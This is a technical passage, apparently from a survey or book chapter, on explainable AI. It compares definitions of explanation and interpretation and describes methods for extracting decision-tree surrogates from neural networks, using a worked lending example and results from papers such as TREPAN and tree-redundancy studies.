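Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, use the terms more like Ciatto and colleagues do. They consulted six dictionaries and reference works and found that most define "interpretation" using "explain" or "explanation", which makes the definitions circular. They built on the exception, Wikipedia's entry, which refers to assigning meanings. They define explaining as describing facts about a model in a way that helps a human understand something related to those facts. The output, here the tree, is the explanans, and interpreting is assigning a meaning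 to it.

Palacio and colleagues treat meaning as fairly public, comparing it to a contract about how to read symbols, such as an agreement that red marks high values on a heat map. For the lender's tree, the contract might define which salaries belong to income band 2 and specify that a leaf shows what the network would probably decide. An applicant who doesn't know these terms doesn't know the agreed meaning. Palacio and colleagues say that fitting the interpretation to his mental model would speed up his understanding without changing its essence. For Ciatto and colleagues, by contrast, the meaning he assigns depends on his own state of mind.

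The two accounts also differ about software. Ciatto and colleagues count a program that reads the tree to check the network's decisions as a reader. Palacio and colleagues reserve explanation for humans and regard such a program as part of a verification system.

*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) defines interpretation even more broadly, as a function from inputs to meanings that belongs to a "bearer", which may be a person or a model. Under this definition, the lender's network is itself an interpreter because it assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each applicant, and the tree describes how it interprets. Jörn Hees co-wrote both this paper and *XAI Handbook*, so the two definitions probably serve different purposes. Blandfort and colleagues wanted one method for comparing human annotators with classifiers, and they can call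 a classification an interpretation without claiming much about whether the classifier understands anything.

### The tree as evidence

The officer might draw both true and false conclusions about the network from the same two-test tree. She might correctly conclude that the network refuses applicants whose bands are both below 2. She might also conclude that it checks income first and looks at savings only if income is low, which is false because the network always uses both.

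Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) build this difference into their definitions in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They define evidence as any objective information drawn from a model, such as gradients, parameters or a tree that mimics the model. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what the evidence means, and an explanation is the answer to a "why" question that results from applying that hypothesis to the evidence.

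Their example of attention weights shows why this is useful. Some networks use these numbers to weight the parts of an input, and researchers commonly assumed each one showed how important a word was to the output. Rizzo and colleagues report that later work disproved this hypothesis, although the numbers themselves were genuine.

The framework works less well for measurement. Rizzo and colleagues suggest scoring the faithfulness of an explanation as Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ, a sum over the model's processing steps, where φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes step i and εᵢ is the evidence's "explanatory potential", or how much it influences that step. But an analyst builds a surrogate tree after training, so the tree influences none of the network's steps. Every εᵢ is therefore zero, and so is Φ, whatever the officer concludes.

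The framework measures explanatory potential differently for SHAP, a method that scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. For SHAP, it is the share of possible predictions that the method used. A tree fitted to all 16 decisions would score 1 on that measure. The framework therefore doesn't settle the status of surrogate trees, although it gives a tree of this kind as an example of evidence.

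Zhong also treats the tree as evidence but adds the step of explaining it to someone else. He borrows two terms from knowledge management research. "Sense-reading" is interpreting information one receives, and "sense-giving" is conveying a meaning to somebody else. The analyst interprets the evidence, selects some of it and gives an account to the applicant, who then interprets that account in his own way. Zhong's scheme includes software modules such as InterpretModel, but he stresses that they only extract or organise candidate evidence.

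A tree diagram's place in the scheme depends on how it was produced. In the lending case, one module gathers the network's decisions, another fits the tree, and a third selects the rules and words them for a particular audience. If the lender had used the tree itself to make decisions, the same diagram would have come from the module that reads the model directly.

Zhong also wants a record of each claim's source, scope, assumptions and limitations. The record for the two-test tree would show that the tree is wrong about two applicants, which a letter to a customer could easily leave out. That seems sensible, but there is still little evidence that the scheme helps anyone. Zhong applied it himself to a range of methods and compared three more closely. He did not run a user study or check whether other people would classify the methods the same way.

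### The official definitions

The draft specification that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated that March defines an explanation as the result of expressing a reason in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding an explanation. The tree diagram would be an explanation, or at least contain several, and the officer's understanding of it would be an interpretation. A note adds that people can also form interpretations directly from observation. For example, an applicant who submitted enough cases might work out the role of savings without an explanation.

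The reason can be a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected how the system made the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for the decision, with no assumption about what affected the system. For example, "Both bands are below 2" is sufficient for a refusal even if the network computed nothing like it. Under the draft, a surrogate can therefore supply explanations even if it works quite differently from the model. Rosenfeld and Richardson also recognise justifications that need no connection to a model's logic, but they keep these separate from interpretations.

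The draft's definition of an explanation mentions only "humans", but its definition of explainability, which ISO/IEC kept in the edition published in September 2025, refers to a given human audience. So the two-test tree could count as an explanation because the officer can follow it, while the system remains unexplainable to the applicant.

Neither NIST publication has a term for the tree itself. The tree can only help produce the mental representations that Broniatowski's 2021 report describes, and it might help answer either the "how" or the "why" question in NIST's later risk framework.

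### What survives relabelling

Most of the definitions distinguish the tree from a person's understanding of it, whatever they call the two, so claims about that distinction can be restated in another definition's terms. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect one interpretation to lead to different explanations, while Zhong expects one account to receive different interpretations. Both mean that the officer and the applicant can look at the same tree and understand it differently. Both can also agree that an accurate tree may be unreadable.

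The accounts do differ on when the lender first has an explanation. The table runs roughly from the earliest point to the latest.

| Account | Name for the tree | When there is an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | Part of an interpretans | Once somebody can deduce the decision from the weights |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Product of explaining | Once the analyst extracts the tree, if an aim to clarify is enough |
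| Palacio and colleagues | Explanans | Once the analyst extracts the tree, if it helps a human understand |
| ISO/IEC draft | Explanation | Once somebody expresses a reason in a form humans can understand |
| Rizzo and colleagues | Evidence | Once somebody applies a hypothesis about its meaning |
| Zhong | Candidate evidence | Once the lender gives somebody an account based on it |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Interpretation | Once the user understands |
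| Broniatowski | Neither term | Once the user forms the right mental representation |

Suppose the lender sends the tree to an applicant who cannot follow it, and he complains that he never received an explanation. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, an inspector could reject the complaint after checking the lender's arithmetic. Under Zhong's, she would also need to see what the lender sent. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's, she would have to ask the applicant whether he understood the tree, and his complaint would be justified because he did not.

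## Extracting a decision tree from a network

Extracting a decision tree from a network can take very little code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying models through decision trees, does it in five lines of Python. Two lines train a network, one records the network's predictions for the training data, and two fit a tree to those predictions, with at most three tests on any path.

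*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains that the tree is trained on the model's predictions instead of true outcomes so that any disagreement between the tree and the model is a deficiency of the tree's rules, whether or not the model is correct.

### Growing the lender's tree by hand

The analyst first runs the network on all 16 applicants and gets ten approvals and six refusals. A tree with no tests would approve everyone and match the network on ten of them.

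The tree's first test can check whether the income band or the savings band is at least 1, 2 or 3, which gives six possible tests. Four of them tie for best, each matching the network on 12 of the 16 applicants (75%). Tree-learning programs usually choose by a finer measure, such as Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each decision in a group. It is zero when all the decisions in a group are the same.

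For the whole set, the impurity is 1 − (10/16)² − (6/16)² = 0.469. The test "income at least 2" creates two groups of eight. One has seven approvals and one refusal (impurity 0.219), and the other has three approvals and five refusals (impurity 0.469). The average is 0.344, so the test lowers impurity by 0.125. "Income at least 1" lowers it by only 0.094. "Savings at least 2" lowers it by the same amount as "income at least 2" because the network treats the two bands alike, so the program has to pick one.

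Suppose it picks income. It then repeats the search inside each branch. Adding "savings at least 2" to the low-income branch produces the two-test tree from earlier, which matches 14 applicants. After that, progress is uneven:

| Tests in the tree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most applicants it can match | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The third test doesn't improve agreement by itself. To stop approving the applicant with income 2 and savings 0, the tree must first separate savings band 0 from the rest of the high-income branch. That leaves one approved and one refused applicant together, which only a further test can separate. A program that stopped when a test failed to improve agreement would stop at 14. Gini impurity falls at every step, so a program that uses it keeps going. Many programs grow a large tree and then prune it, removing tests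 that don't improve agreement on inputs they had set aside.

A tree needs seven leaves to agree exactly with the network. Each leaf covers a rectangle in the grid of applicants. Any rectangle that contains two of the three refused applicants whose bands add up to 2 also contains an applicant the network approves, so those three need separate leaves. The four approved applicants whose bands add up to 3 also need separate leaves, because any rectangle that contains two of them also contains a refused applicant. Seven leaves require six tests, because a tree of yes-or-no tests always has one fewer test than it has leaves.

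Finer bands make the tree larger even though the rule stays just as simple. If both bands ran from 0 to 99 and the network approved totals of at least 99, an exact tree would need 199 leaves.

Choosing the best Gini test at each step produces a seven-leaf tree, but one of its paths has four tests, while a better layout needs no more than three. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding the best tree is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a fast method that always works, so programs build trees step by step despite such flaws.

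### Inventing applicants to ask about

An analyst can run the network on all 16 applicants, but not on every combination of 30 inputs. Each test in the tree also divides the lender's records further, leaving fewer for each new branch. Suppose the records contained nobody with income 2 and savings 0, or with income 0 and savings 2. The two-test tree would match the network on every record, and the analyst would not see its two errors. However, the analyst can make up an applicant and run the network on it to get a decision.

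TREPAN, an early algorithm that researchers still use as a benchmark, relies on this. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) had it consider at least 1,000 real or generated inputs before choosing each test. To generate an input, it draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, subject to the tests on the path so far. It could therefore create the missing applicant with income 2 and savings 0, as long as the file contained some people in that income band and some in that savings band. But drawing features separately ignores correlations between them, so TREPAN may query the network about people who would never apply.

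TREPAN first expands the branch where it can gain the most fidelity. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those for which the tree's decision differs from the network's. After the lender's first test, this product is 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.19 for the low-income branch and 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.06 for the high-income branch, so TREPAN would expand the low-income branch first. It stops dividing a branch once a statistical estimate shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same decision. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

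TREPAN's tests can combine several conditions by requiring that at least m of n are true. One such test reproduces the lender's whole model by approving an applicant if at least three of these six conditions hold: income at least 1, at least 2, at least 3, and savings at least 1, at least 2, at least 3. This works because the number of true conditions equals the sum of the income and savings bands. Craven and Shavlik count each condition as one symbol, so by their measure this test is as complex as six ordinary ones. TREPAN builds such tests by adding one condition at a time, and it can get stuck before it reaches this one.

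"Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks" tests TREPAN on four tasks and measures accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
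| Gene promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This is probably because the network can label as many extra inputs as the program needs. Craven and Shavlik describe the trees as close approximations of their networks, which seems generous for promoters, where the tree's answer differed from the network's on one example in seven. The tree's answers matched the true answers more often than they matched the network's.

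Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, changed the way of generating inputs. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the correlations that TREPAN ignores. The path to a branch sets a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ for each feature i. The algorithm picks curve j with probability proportional to

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

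where φⱼ is the curve's weight, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are its mean and spread for feature i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is the share of the curve that lies within the limits. The algorithm then draws an input from that part of the curve, so every draw lands in the branch. The older "born-again trees" method draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever misses. If each of ten tests halves the inputs, only about one draw in 1,000 reaches the bottom of the tree.

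Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those that CART, another standard program, fitted to the network's answers on the training data alone. They measured fidelity by F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and has a maximum of 1. For neural networks, their trees scored 0.997 against CART's 0.964 on skin disease data, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer data. The gain on breast cancer data was very small, from 0.949 with CART to 0.956 with their method.

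The trees also became more repeatable with more samples. The researchers extracted ten trees from one random forest (a model that combines many trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. On average, two trees had the same test at 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per test, and at 67% with 20,000. For the born-again method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same step-by-step search would build from unlimited data. The proof holds for a given tree size and input distribution, and it doesn't show that this ideal tree is close to the network.

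### Using the weights

All of these methods are pedagogical, meaning they ignore the network's internals. "Decompositional" methods use its connections and weights. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes how early decompositional methods worked.

Suppose a neuron receives the answers to the six yes-or-no conditions above, each with weight 1, and outputs "approve" when the total reaches 3. The KT algorithm searches for combinations of positively weighted inputs that are enough to activate the neuron, then determines which negatively weighted inputs must be absent. Here any three of the six conditions are enough, which makes 20 combinations. The number of combinations to search can double with every added input. The M-of-N method instead groups connections with similar weights and gives each group its average weight. Here it would find the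 single rule "three of six". For a network with several layers, KT extracts rules layer by layer, then substitutes them into one another until none refers to a hidden neuron.

Some of these methods change the network before extracting rules from it. M-of-N removes unimportant groups of connections and retrains the network, and NeuroRule prunes it. The rules describe the altered network, so the lender would still have to check them against the one it uses. Later methods can handle larger networks. *Bern2Edge* (2026) cites DeepRED, which uses decision trees to describe the behaviour of each hidden layer, and ECLAIRE, which scales better.

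A newer approach converts the network exactly. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many networks consist of linear pieces. For a given input, the set of neurons above zero determines which weighted sum the network computes. The paper's algorithm, RENTT, builds a tree whose tests determine which linear piece applies and whose leaves use the formula for that piece.

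The lender's two neurons never fall below zero, so all 16 applicants fall in the same linear piece of the network, and the tree reduces to a single test on the sum of the two bands.

That test is short and exact, but it combines both features, and in a realistic network each test may combine hundreds. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate how much each feature matters. They also report that the method may not scale to tasks such as image recognition. For networks whose neurons aren't piecewise linear, the conversion is approximate.

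*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) avoids approximation in a different way. It designs networks so that a logical formula can be read directly from them when every neuron meets a certain condition. Like OpenAI's sparse models, this approach helps only developers who plan for it before training.

The main advantage of using the weights is that the tree can be guaranteed to agree with the network on every input. A pedagogical method can guarantee agreement only on the inputs it has queried, so it must query every input to give the same guarantee, as it can with the lender's 16 applicants.

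### What has improved since

The basic method has changed little since 1996, and some current practice is simpler than TREPAN. For example, to build a global surrogate, the *ReasonX* code relabels the training data without generating extra inputs. Most of the progress has been in the size of the trees, the search for the best tree and the choice of queries.

In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) aimed for fewer and shorter rules. Their method gives more weight to errors on rarer classes. They compared it with TREPAN and four other methods on eight datasets, repeating each run 100 times. On a credit dataset with 1,000 cases, CORTEX used 12 rules on average and matched a two-layer network on 87.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for TREPAN.

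An ordinary decision tree matched the network on 100% of cases in all eight datasets, but Kopanja and colleagues built the surrogates from the test data and seem to have scored them on the same data. A tree can keep splitting its training data until it matches the network on every case in it, so the perfect score is little evidence that the tree would match the network on new cases or that the other methods are unnecessary.

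Their counts of TREPAN's rules also look wrong. On every dataset, the average is between 1,505 and 1,530 and the standard deviation is about 885, even though the datasets range from mushrooms to loans. A counter that wasn't reset between runs would probably produce this pattern.

Other researchers have replaced the step-by-step search with an exact one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers for optimal trees can produce optimal surrogates if an analyst gives them the model's outputs as labels. The survey also describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest into the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction on every input. But even checking whether a tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, so analysts often settle for agreement on a finite sample.

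Huang and Jin (2025), in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, choose queries more carefully. Their program keeps track of every tree that fits the answers so far and picks the input on which those trees are most evenly divided. In their worked example, seven queries reduce 432 candidate trees to one, but the example has three yes-or-no features and so only eight possible inputs, which means the method saved one query. Their largest test had about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidate trees but only 32 possible inputs. A network also doesn't meet the method's assumption that the hidden model is a tree of known depth.

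Language models can now do the extraction. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a calculator that returned the predictions of models trained on stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra wrote its surrogates as formulas rather than trees. On average, these reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a formula an analyst specified. But they had a median of 128 terms, against the analyst's 42, which may account for much of the gain. Access to the weights hardly helped. For the two networks on which Liu and Yang tested this, the formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them.

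Testing one feature at a time still limits how closely a tree can match a network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the fidelity of local surrogates as the underlying networks became more complex. Ordinary trees lost fidelity because they approximate a smooth boundary with a staircase, as the lender's tree does with its seven leaves. Trees with gradual splits stayed much closer to the networks.

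The papers use different data and different measures of fidelity, so their results don't give a single rate of progress. The newer methods can copy a model more closely or with fewer rules than the older ones, but there is still a trade-off between fidelity and the number of rules.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A tree's fidelity to the network can differ from its accuracy about the world. Suppose the lender discovers that the eight applicants with a savings band of at least 2 would repay a loan and the other eight would not.

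| Model | Matches the network | Right about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Two-test tree | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| "Approve if savings are at least 2" | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| "Approve if income is at least 2" | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The two-test tree is the best surrogate for the network, although the savings rule would be the best lending policy. The two single-test rules agree with the network equally often, but one always predicts repayment correctly and the other does so only half the time.

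High fidelity limits how far a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the network's. The two-test tree disagrees with the network on two applicants, so it can be right about at most two more or two fewer than the network is. A very faithful surrogate of a bad model will therefore be about as bad. In Kopanja and colleagues' experiment, a two-layer network sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into 29 classes with 26.7% accuracy. Rules from an extraction method called C4.5-PANE matched the network on 86.6% of cases and had an accuracy of 26.5%.

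A surrogate for a model that predicts numbers can also match the model closely but predict actual outcomes less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula reproduced 92% of the variation in those predictions. On actual costs, it scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the network scored 0.87. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. Both formulas were linear, so the difference between their scores came from the values they were fitted to.

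The first formula is the better one for understanding what the network does, even though the second predicts costs more accurately. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) likewise argues that a tree that approximates a model more closely is a better interpretation of it, even if the model performs poorly. The paper's neural network for classifying wines had an F1 score of only 0.795. The tree extracted from it, which had 31 nodes including leaves, scored 0.755 against the true classes and 0.913 against the network's predictions.

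They also show why someone might want a faithful copy of a faulty model. They trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included an input that gives away the answer, the time until the cancer returned. All ten of the small trees they extracted used that input, and six used it for the first test. An analyst who read the trees could have spotted the mistake.

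### What the analyst chooses

A second analyst would have to copy the first analyst's choices to repeat an extraction, and most of those choices would affect even the lender's small tree.

| Choice | Effect on the lender's tree |
|---|---|
| Which inputs to use, and how often each occurs | Without two of the 16 applicants, the two-test tree looks perfect |
| Kinds of test | An exact copy needs six tests on single bands, or one test on their sum |
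| Size limit | One test matches 12 applicants, two match 14 and six match all 16 |
| Splitting criterion | Gini impurity favours starting with "at least 2", but TREPAN's criterion favours "at least 3" |
| Loss, or the cost of each kind of error | If wrong approvals cost more, a leaf with one approved and one refused applicant outputs "refuse" |
| Random seed | It can decide whether the first test is on income or savings |

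TREPAN's criterion instead divides a test's information gain by a measure of how evenly the test splits the inputs, which favours tests that separate off a small group.

The tree's measured fidelity also depends on which inputs the analyst tests it on. The two-test tree agrees with the network on 87.5% of possible applicants, but if 30% of actual applicants have one of the two combinations it gets wrong, it agrees on only 70% of them.

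Surrogates that differ only in their random seed may have similar fidelity but explain the network differently. *AtomEx* (2026) describes such surrogates for an image classifier. For pictures of beagles, three of them had fidelity between 98.8% and 99.5%, but the image regions that two of them used as evidence for "beagle" had an overlap of only 0.55, where 1 would mean identical regions. *φ-Table* (2025) found that a surrogate's stability and fidelity often diverge, and recommends reporting both.

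The *ReasonX* code sets a seed for the network but not for the tree. Scikit-learn, the Python library it uses, breaks ties between equally good tests at random unless the analyst sets a seed. If an analyst ran the tree-fitting lines twice on the lender's 16 decisions, the first tree could start with income and the second with savings.

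## How the same model can be shown in different forms

After extracting a tree, the analyst still has to decide how to show it to the loan officer. She also has to decide how to show the network, and a better display of the network might make the tree unnecessary. Ciatto and colleagues object to frameworks that treat interpretability as a property of the model itself, because different readers may find different representations of the same model easiest to understand.

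The analyst could easily draw a decision-boundary plot for the lender by putting income on one axis and savings on the other, marking the network's 16 decisions, and drawing a line between approvals and refusals. The line is a straight diagonal, so the officer can see that the income and savings bands count equally and that more of one makes up for less of the other. She would struggle to get that from the weights, where savings count against the applicant in neuron A. The analyst hasn't changed the network or built a surrogate.

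However, a flat plot has only two axes. If the network also used an applicant's debts, the analyst would need one plot for each level of debt, or a single plot with debt held fixed. An officer who saw only the single plot might not realise that the line moves when debt changes. It was unclear whether people know what information an explanation lacks, so Xuan, Small and colleagues ran an online study with 200 participants.

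### One line or 199 leaves

The lender's model can also be written in one line, as "approve if income plus savings is at least 3". This rule simplifies the network's own arithmetic. A decision tree that makes the same 16 decisions with tests on single bands has seven leaves. Both forms are exact, but the tree is longer, even though decision trees are the usual example of a readable model.

The gap widens as the bands get finer. If each feature has n bands, numbered 0 to n − 1, and the lender approves totals of at least n − 1, the smallest exact tree has 2n − 1 leaves. The proof extends the argument for seven leaves, again using the fact that each leaf covers a rectangle in the grid of applicants.

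- **Approved applicants need at least n leaves.** There are n applicants whose bands add up to exactly n − 1. Of any two, one has the lower income and the other has the lower savings. A rectangle that contains both also contains an applicant with the lower income and the lower savings, whom the lender refuses. So no two of them can share a leaf.
- **Refused applicants need at least n − 1 more.** There are n − 1 applicants whose bands add up to n − 2. A rectangle that contains two of them also contains an applicant with the higher income and the higher savings, whom the lender approves.
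- **A tree with 2n − 1 leaves exists.** It separates the n income bands, then uses one savings test in each band except the top one, where the lender approves everyone. That makes 2(n − 1) + 1 leaves.

| Bands per feature | Length of the rule | Leaves in the tree | Most tests any applicant faces | Cells in a grid of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One line | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | One line | 19 | 5 | 100 |
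| 100 | One line | 199 | 8 | 10,000 |

With 100 bands, the officer could still use the tree to decide a single case in at most eight tests. Learning the lender's policy from it would be much harder, because she would have to notice across 99 savings tests that the savings threshold falls by one each time income rises by one.

For other models, a tree is the shorter form. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if exactly one of the income and savings bands is at least 2. A tree needs only three tests, but no weighted sum of income and savings with a single cutoff gives the same decisions. So an analyst has to look at the model before choosing between a tree and a formula.

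In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (2004), Mues, Huysmans and colleagues took if-then rules that an algorithm had extracted from a neural network and showed them as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, and as decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. They compared how compactly the two forms represented the rules for two real credit-scoring datasets. In the lender's case, a decision diagram could merge the seven leaves into one "approve" and one "refuse", but it would still need all six tests.

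### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

According to Ciatto and colleagues, an analyst ordinarily has to extract a tree from a network before she can show the network in that form. In principle, though, a large class of networks already has an exact tree form. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to rewrite such a network as a tree with exactly the same outputs. As in the exact conversion by Monke and colleagues, the tree's tests determine which neurons are above zero, and each leaf holds the weighted sum that the network then computes.

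In the simplest case, where neurons replace negative sums with zero, each neuron is either on, which means it passes its sum along, or off. Once it is known which neurons in the earlier layers are on, the sum in any neuron of the next layer is a weighted sum of the original inputs. For layer i, the weights in that sum are

(Wᵢ ⊙ aᵢ₋₁)ᵀ … (W₁ ⊙ a₀)ᵀ W₀ᵀ,

where Wᵢ contains the layer's ordinary weights, aᵢ₋₁ has a 1 for each neuron in the previous layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and ⊙ multiplies every weight leaving a neuron by that neuron's 1 or 0.

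Each path through the tree has one test per hidden neuron, and the results determine the weights in later tests. Trees that test weighted sums instead of single features are called oblique. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the same equivalence for fully connected networks of this kind with one output.

Showing a neural network as a decision tree is difficult because the tree can be very large. A network with d hidden neurons becomes a tree of depth d with up to 2ᵈ leaves. Aytekin points out that 64 neurons in the first layer alone would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Conversely, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The network is so compact because its branches share weights,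 whereas a tree diagram has to include every branch separately.

No input can reach many of those branches. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x², and the equivalent tree had 16 leaves. Some of its tests were redundant, such as checking whether x is below 0.32 after establishing that it is below −1.16. Removing the impossible paths left five leaves, each with a straight-line formula. The breaks between the lines fall at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network had not learned that the curve is symmetrical around zero.

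That tree is readable largely because x is a single number. With two inputs, Aytekin's tests already look like "−0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0", and the tree has 39 parameters, compared with 15 for the network. The tree needs about 8 multiplications and additions per input on average, while the network needs 25, but this helps a computer more than a person.

Aytekin says in his abstract that the method works for any activation function, the function a neuron applies to its sum. But for smooth functions the tree becomes infinitely wide, which he concedes "might not be a useful result". Approximating the function with straight pieces keeps the tree finite, but Monke and colleagues note that this may greatly increase the number of regions.

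Perfect fidelity doesn't make a tree readable. A tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves that never disagrees with its network is admissible at every positive δ, but no person could read it. Extraction usually produces a tree short enough to read by letting it disagree with the network on some inputs.

### Conditions that a path does not need

A path through even a short tree can include unnecessary conditions. Suppose an officer used the two-test tree to explain an approval to an applicant in income band 1 and savings band 3. Reading out the path, the officer would say that the applicant was approved because his income band was below 2 and his savings band was at least 2. But the tree approves everyone with a savings band of at least 2, so the income condition is unnecessary, and the applicant might wrongly conclude that his low income helped.

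Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied how often this happens. They rely on the idea of a sufficient reason, which they call an abductive explanation. Let κ be a model that gives input v the output c. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for that output if

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c,

and if no smaller subset of S has the same property. In other words, fixing those features guarantees the output whatever the others are, and none of them can be dropped. For the applicant above, savings alone is a sufficient reason.

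To explain a whole path, Izza and colleagues use its conditions ("savings at least 2") instead of one applicant's exact values ("savings 3"). A path is redundant if it tests a feature that can be dropped without changing the guarantee.

One example is a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. The tree predicts "skip" for long posts. For short ones, it predicts "read" if the thread is new, and otherwise only if the author is known. The path for a short follow-up by a known author therefore has three conditions, but two are enough, because the tree predicts "read" for any short post by a known author.

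Better tree-building cannot always remove the problem. Every exact tree for the lender's network has at least one redundant path. If the first test is on income, the path for the applicant with income 0 and savings 3 includes an income condition, although savings band 3 is enough for approval by itself. If the first test is on savings, the path for the applicant with income 3 and savings 0 includes an unnecessary savings condition.

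Izza and colleagues prove more generally that, with m yes-or-no checks, a path in an exact decision tree can be m times as long as a sufficient reason for its decision. Suppose a lender makes ten such checks and approves anyone who passes at least one. Whatever the order of the checks, a tree that represents this rule exactly has a path on which the applicant fails the first nine and passes the last. That path has ten conditions, but passing the last check is a sufficient reason for approval.

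They also measured redundancy in trees learned from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older tool. In one Interpretable AI tree, trained on lending data, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and those paths covered 80% of possible inputs. On average, a quarter of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary. In published trees from programs that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant.

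Larger trees can have a much higher share of redundant paths. On one mortality dataset in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), 8% of the 56 paths in the Interpretable AI tree were redundant, compared with 61% of the 433 paths in the ITI tree, although the two trees were about equally accurate. In a deep ITI tree for thyroid data, Izza and colleagues found a path of length 40 whose sufficient reasons contained only five or six features. Part of that difference may arise because ITI's trees often test the same feature more than once.

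A program can find these conditions without input from readers. It goes through the features on a path one at a time, ignoring each feature's conditions and checking whether the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different output. If they do, it drops the feature permanently; otherwise, it restores the feature's conditions. For the trees from Interpretable AI, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training.

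From these results, Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But a redundant path still correctly records how the tree reached its output, and someone debugging the tree might prefer it. The results also suggest an easy remedy, which is for an analyst to keep the tree but show the officer sufficient reasons instead of paths. In Ciatto and colleagues' terms, that is a new representation of the same model.

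When the tree is a surrogate, however, its sufficient reasons may not hold for the underlying model. A savings band of 2 is a sufficient reason for approval in the two-test tree, but the lender's network rejects an applicant with savings 2 and income 0.

### How well people use trees, tables and rules

Counting leaves or conditions doesn't show which form people find easier. The few experiments on this give mixed support to trees. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, and the students found trees easier to understand than lists of rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared trees, rules and decision tables in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), and got the best results with tables in which each case matches exactly one entry.

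Huysmans and colleagues measured performance as well as opinion. Their participants classified cases, checked whether a model was consistent with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded how long people took, whether they answered correctly and how confident they felt. All the participants were business students who had never used any of the three forms.

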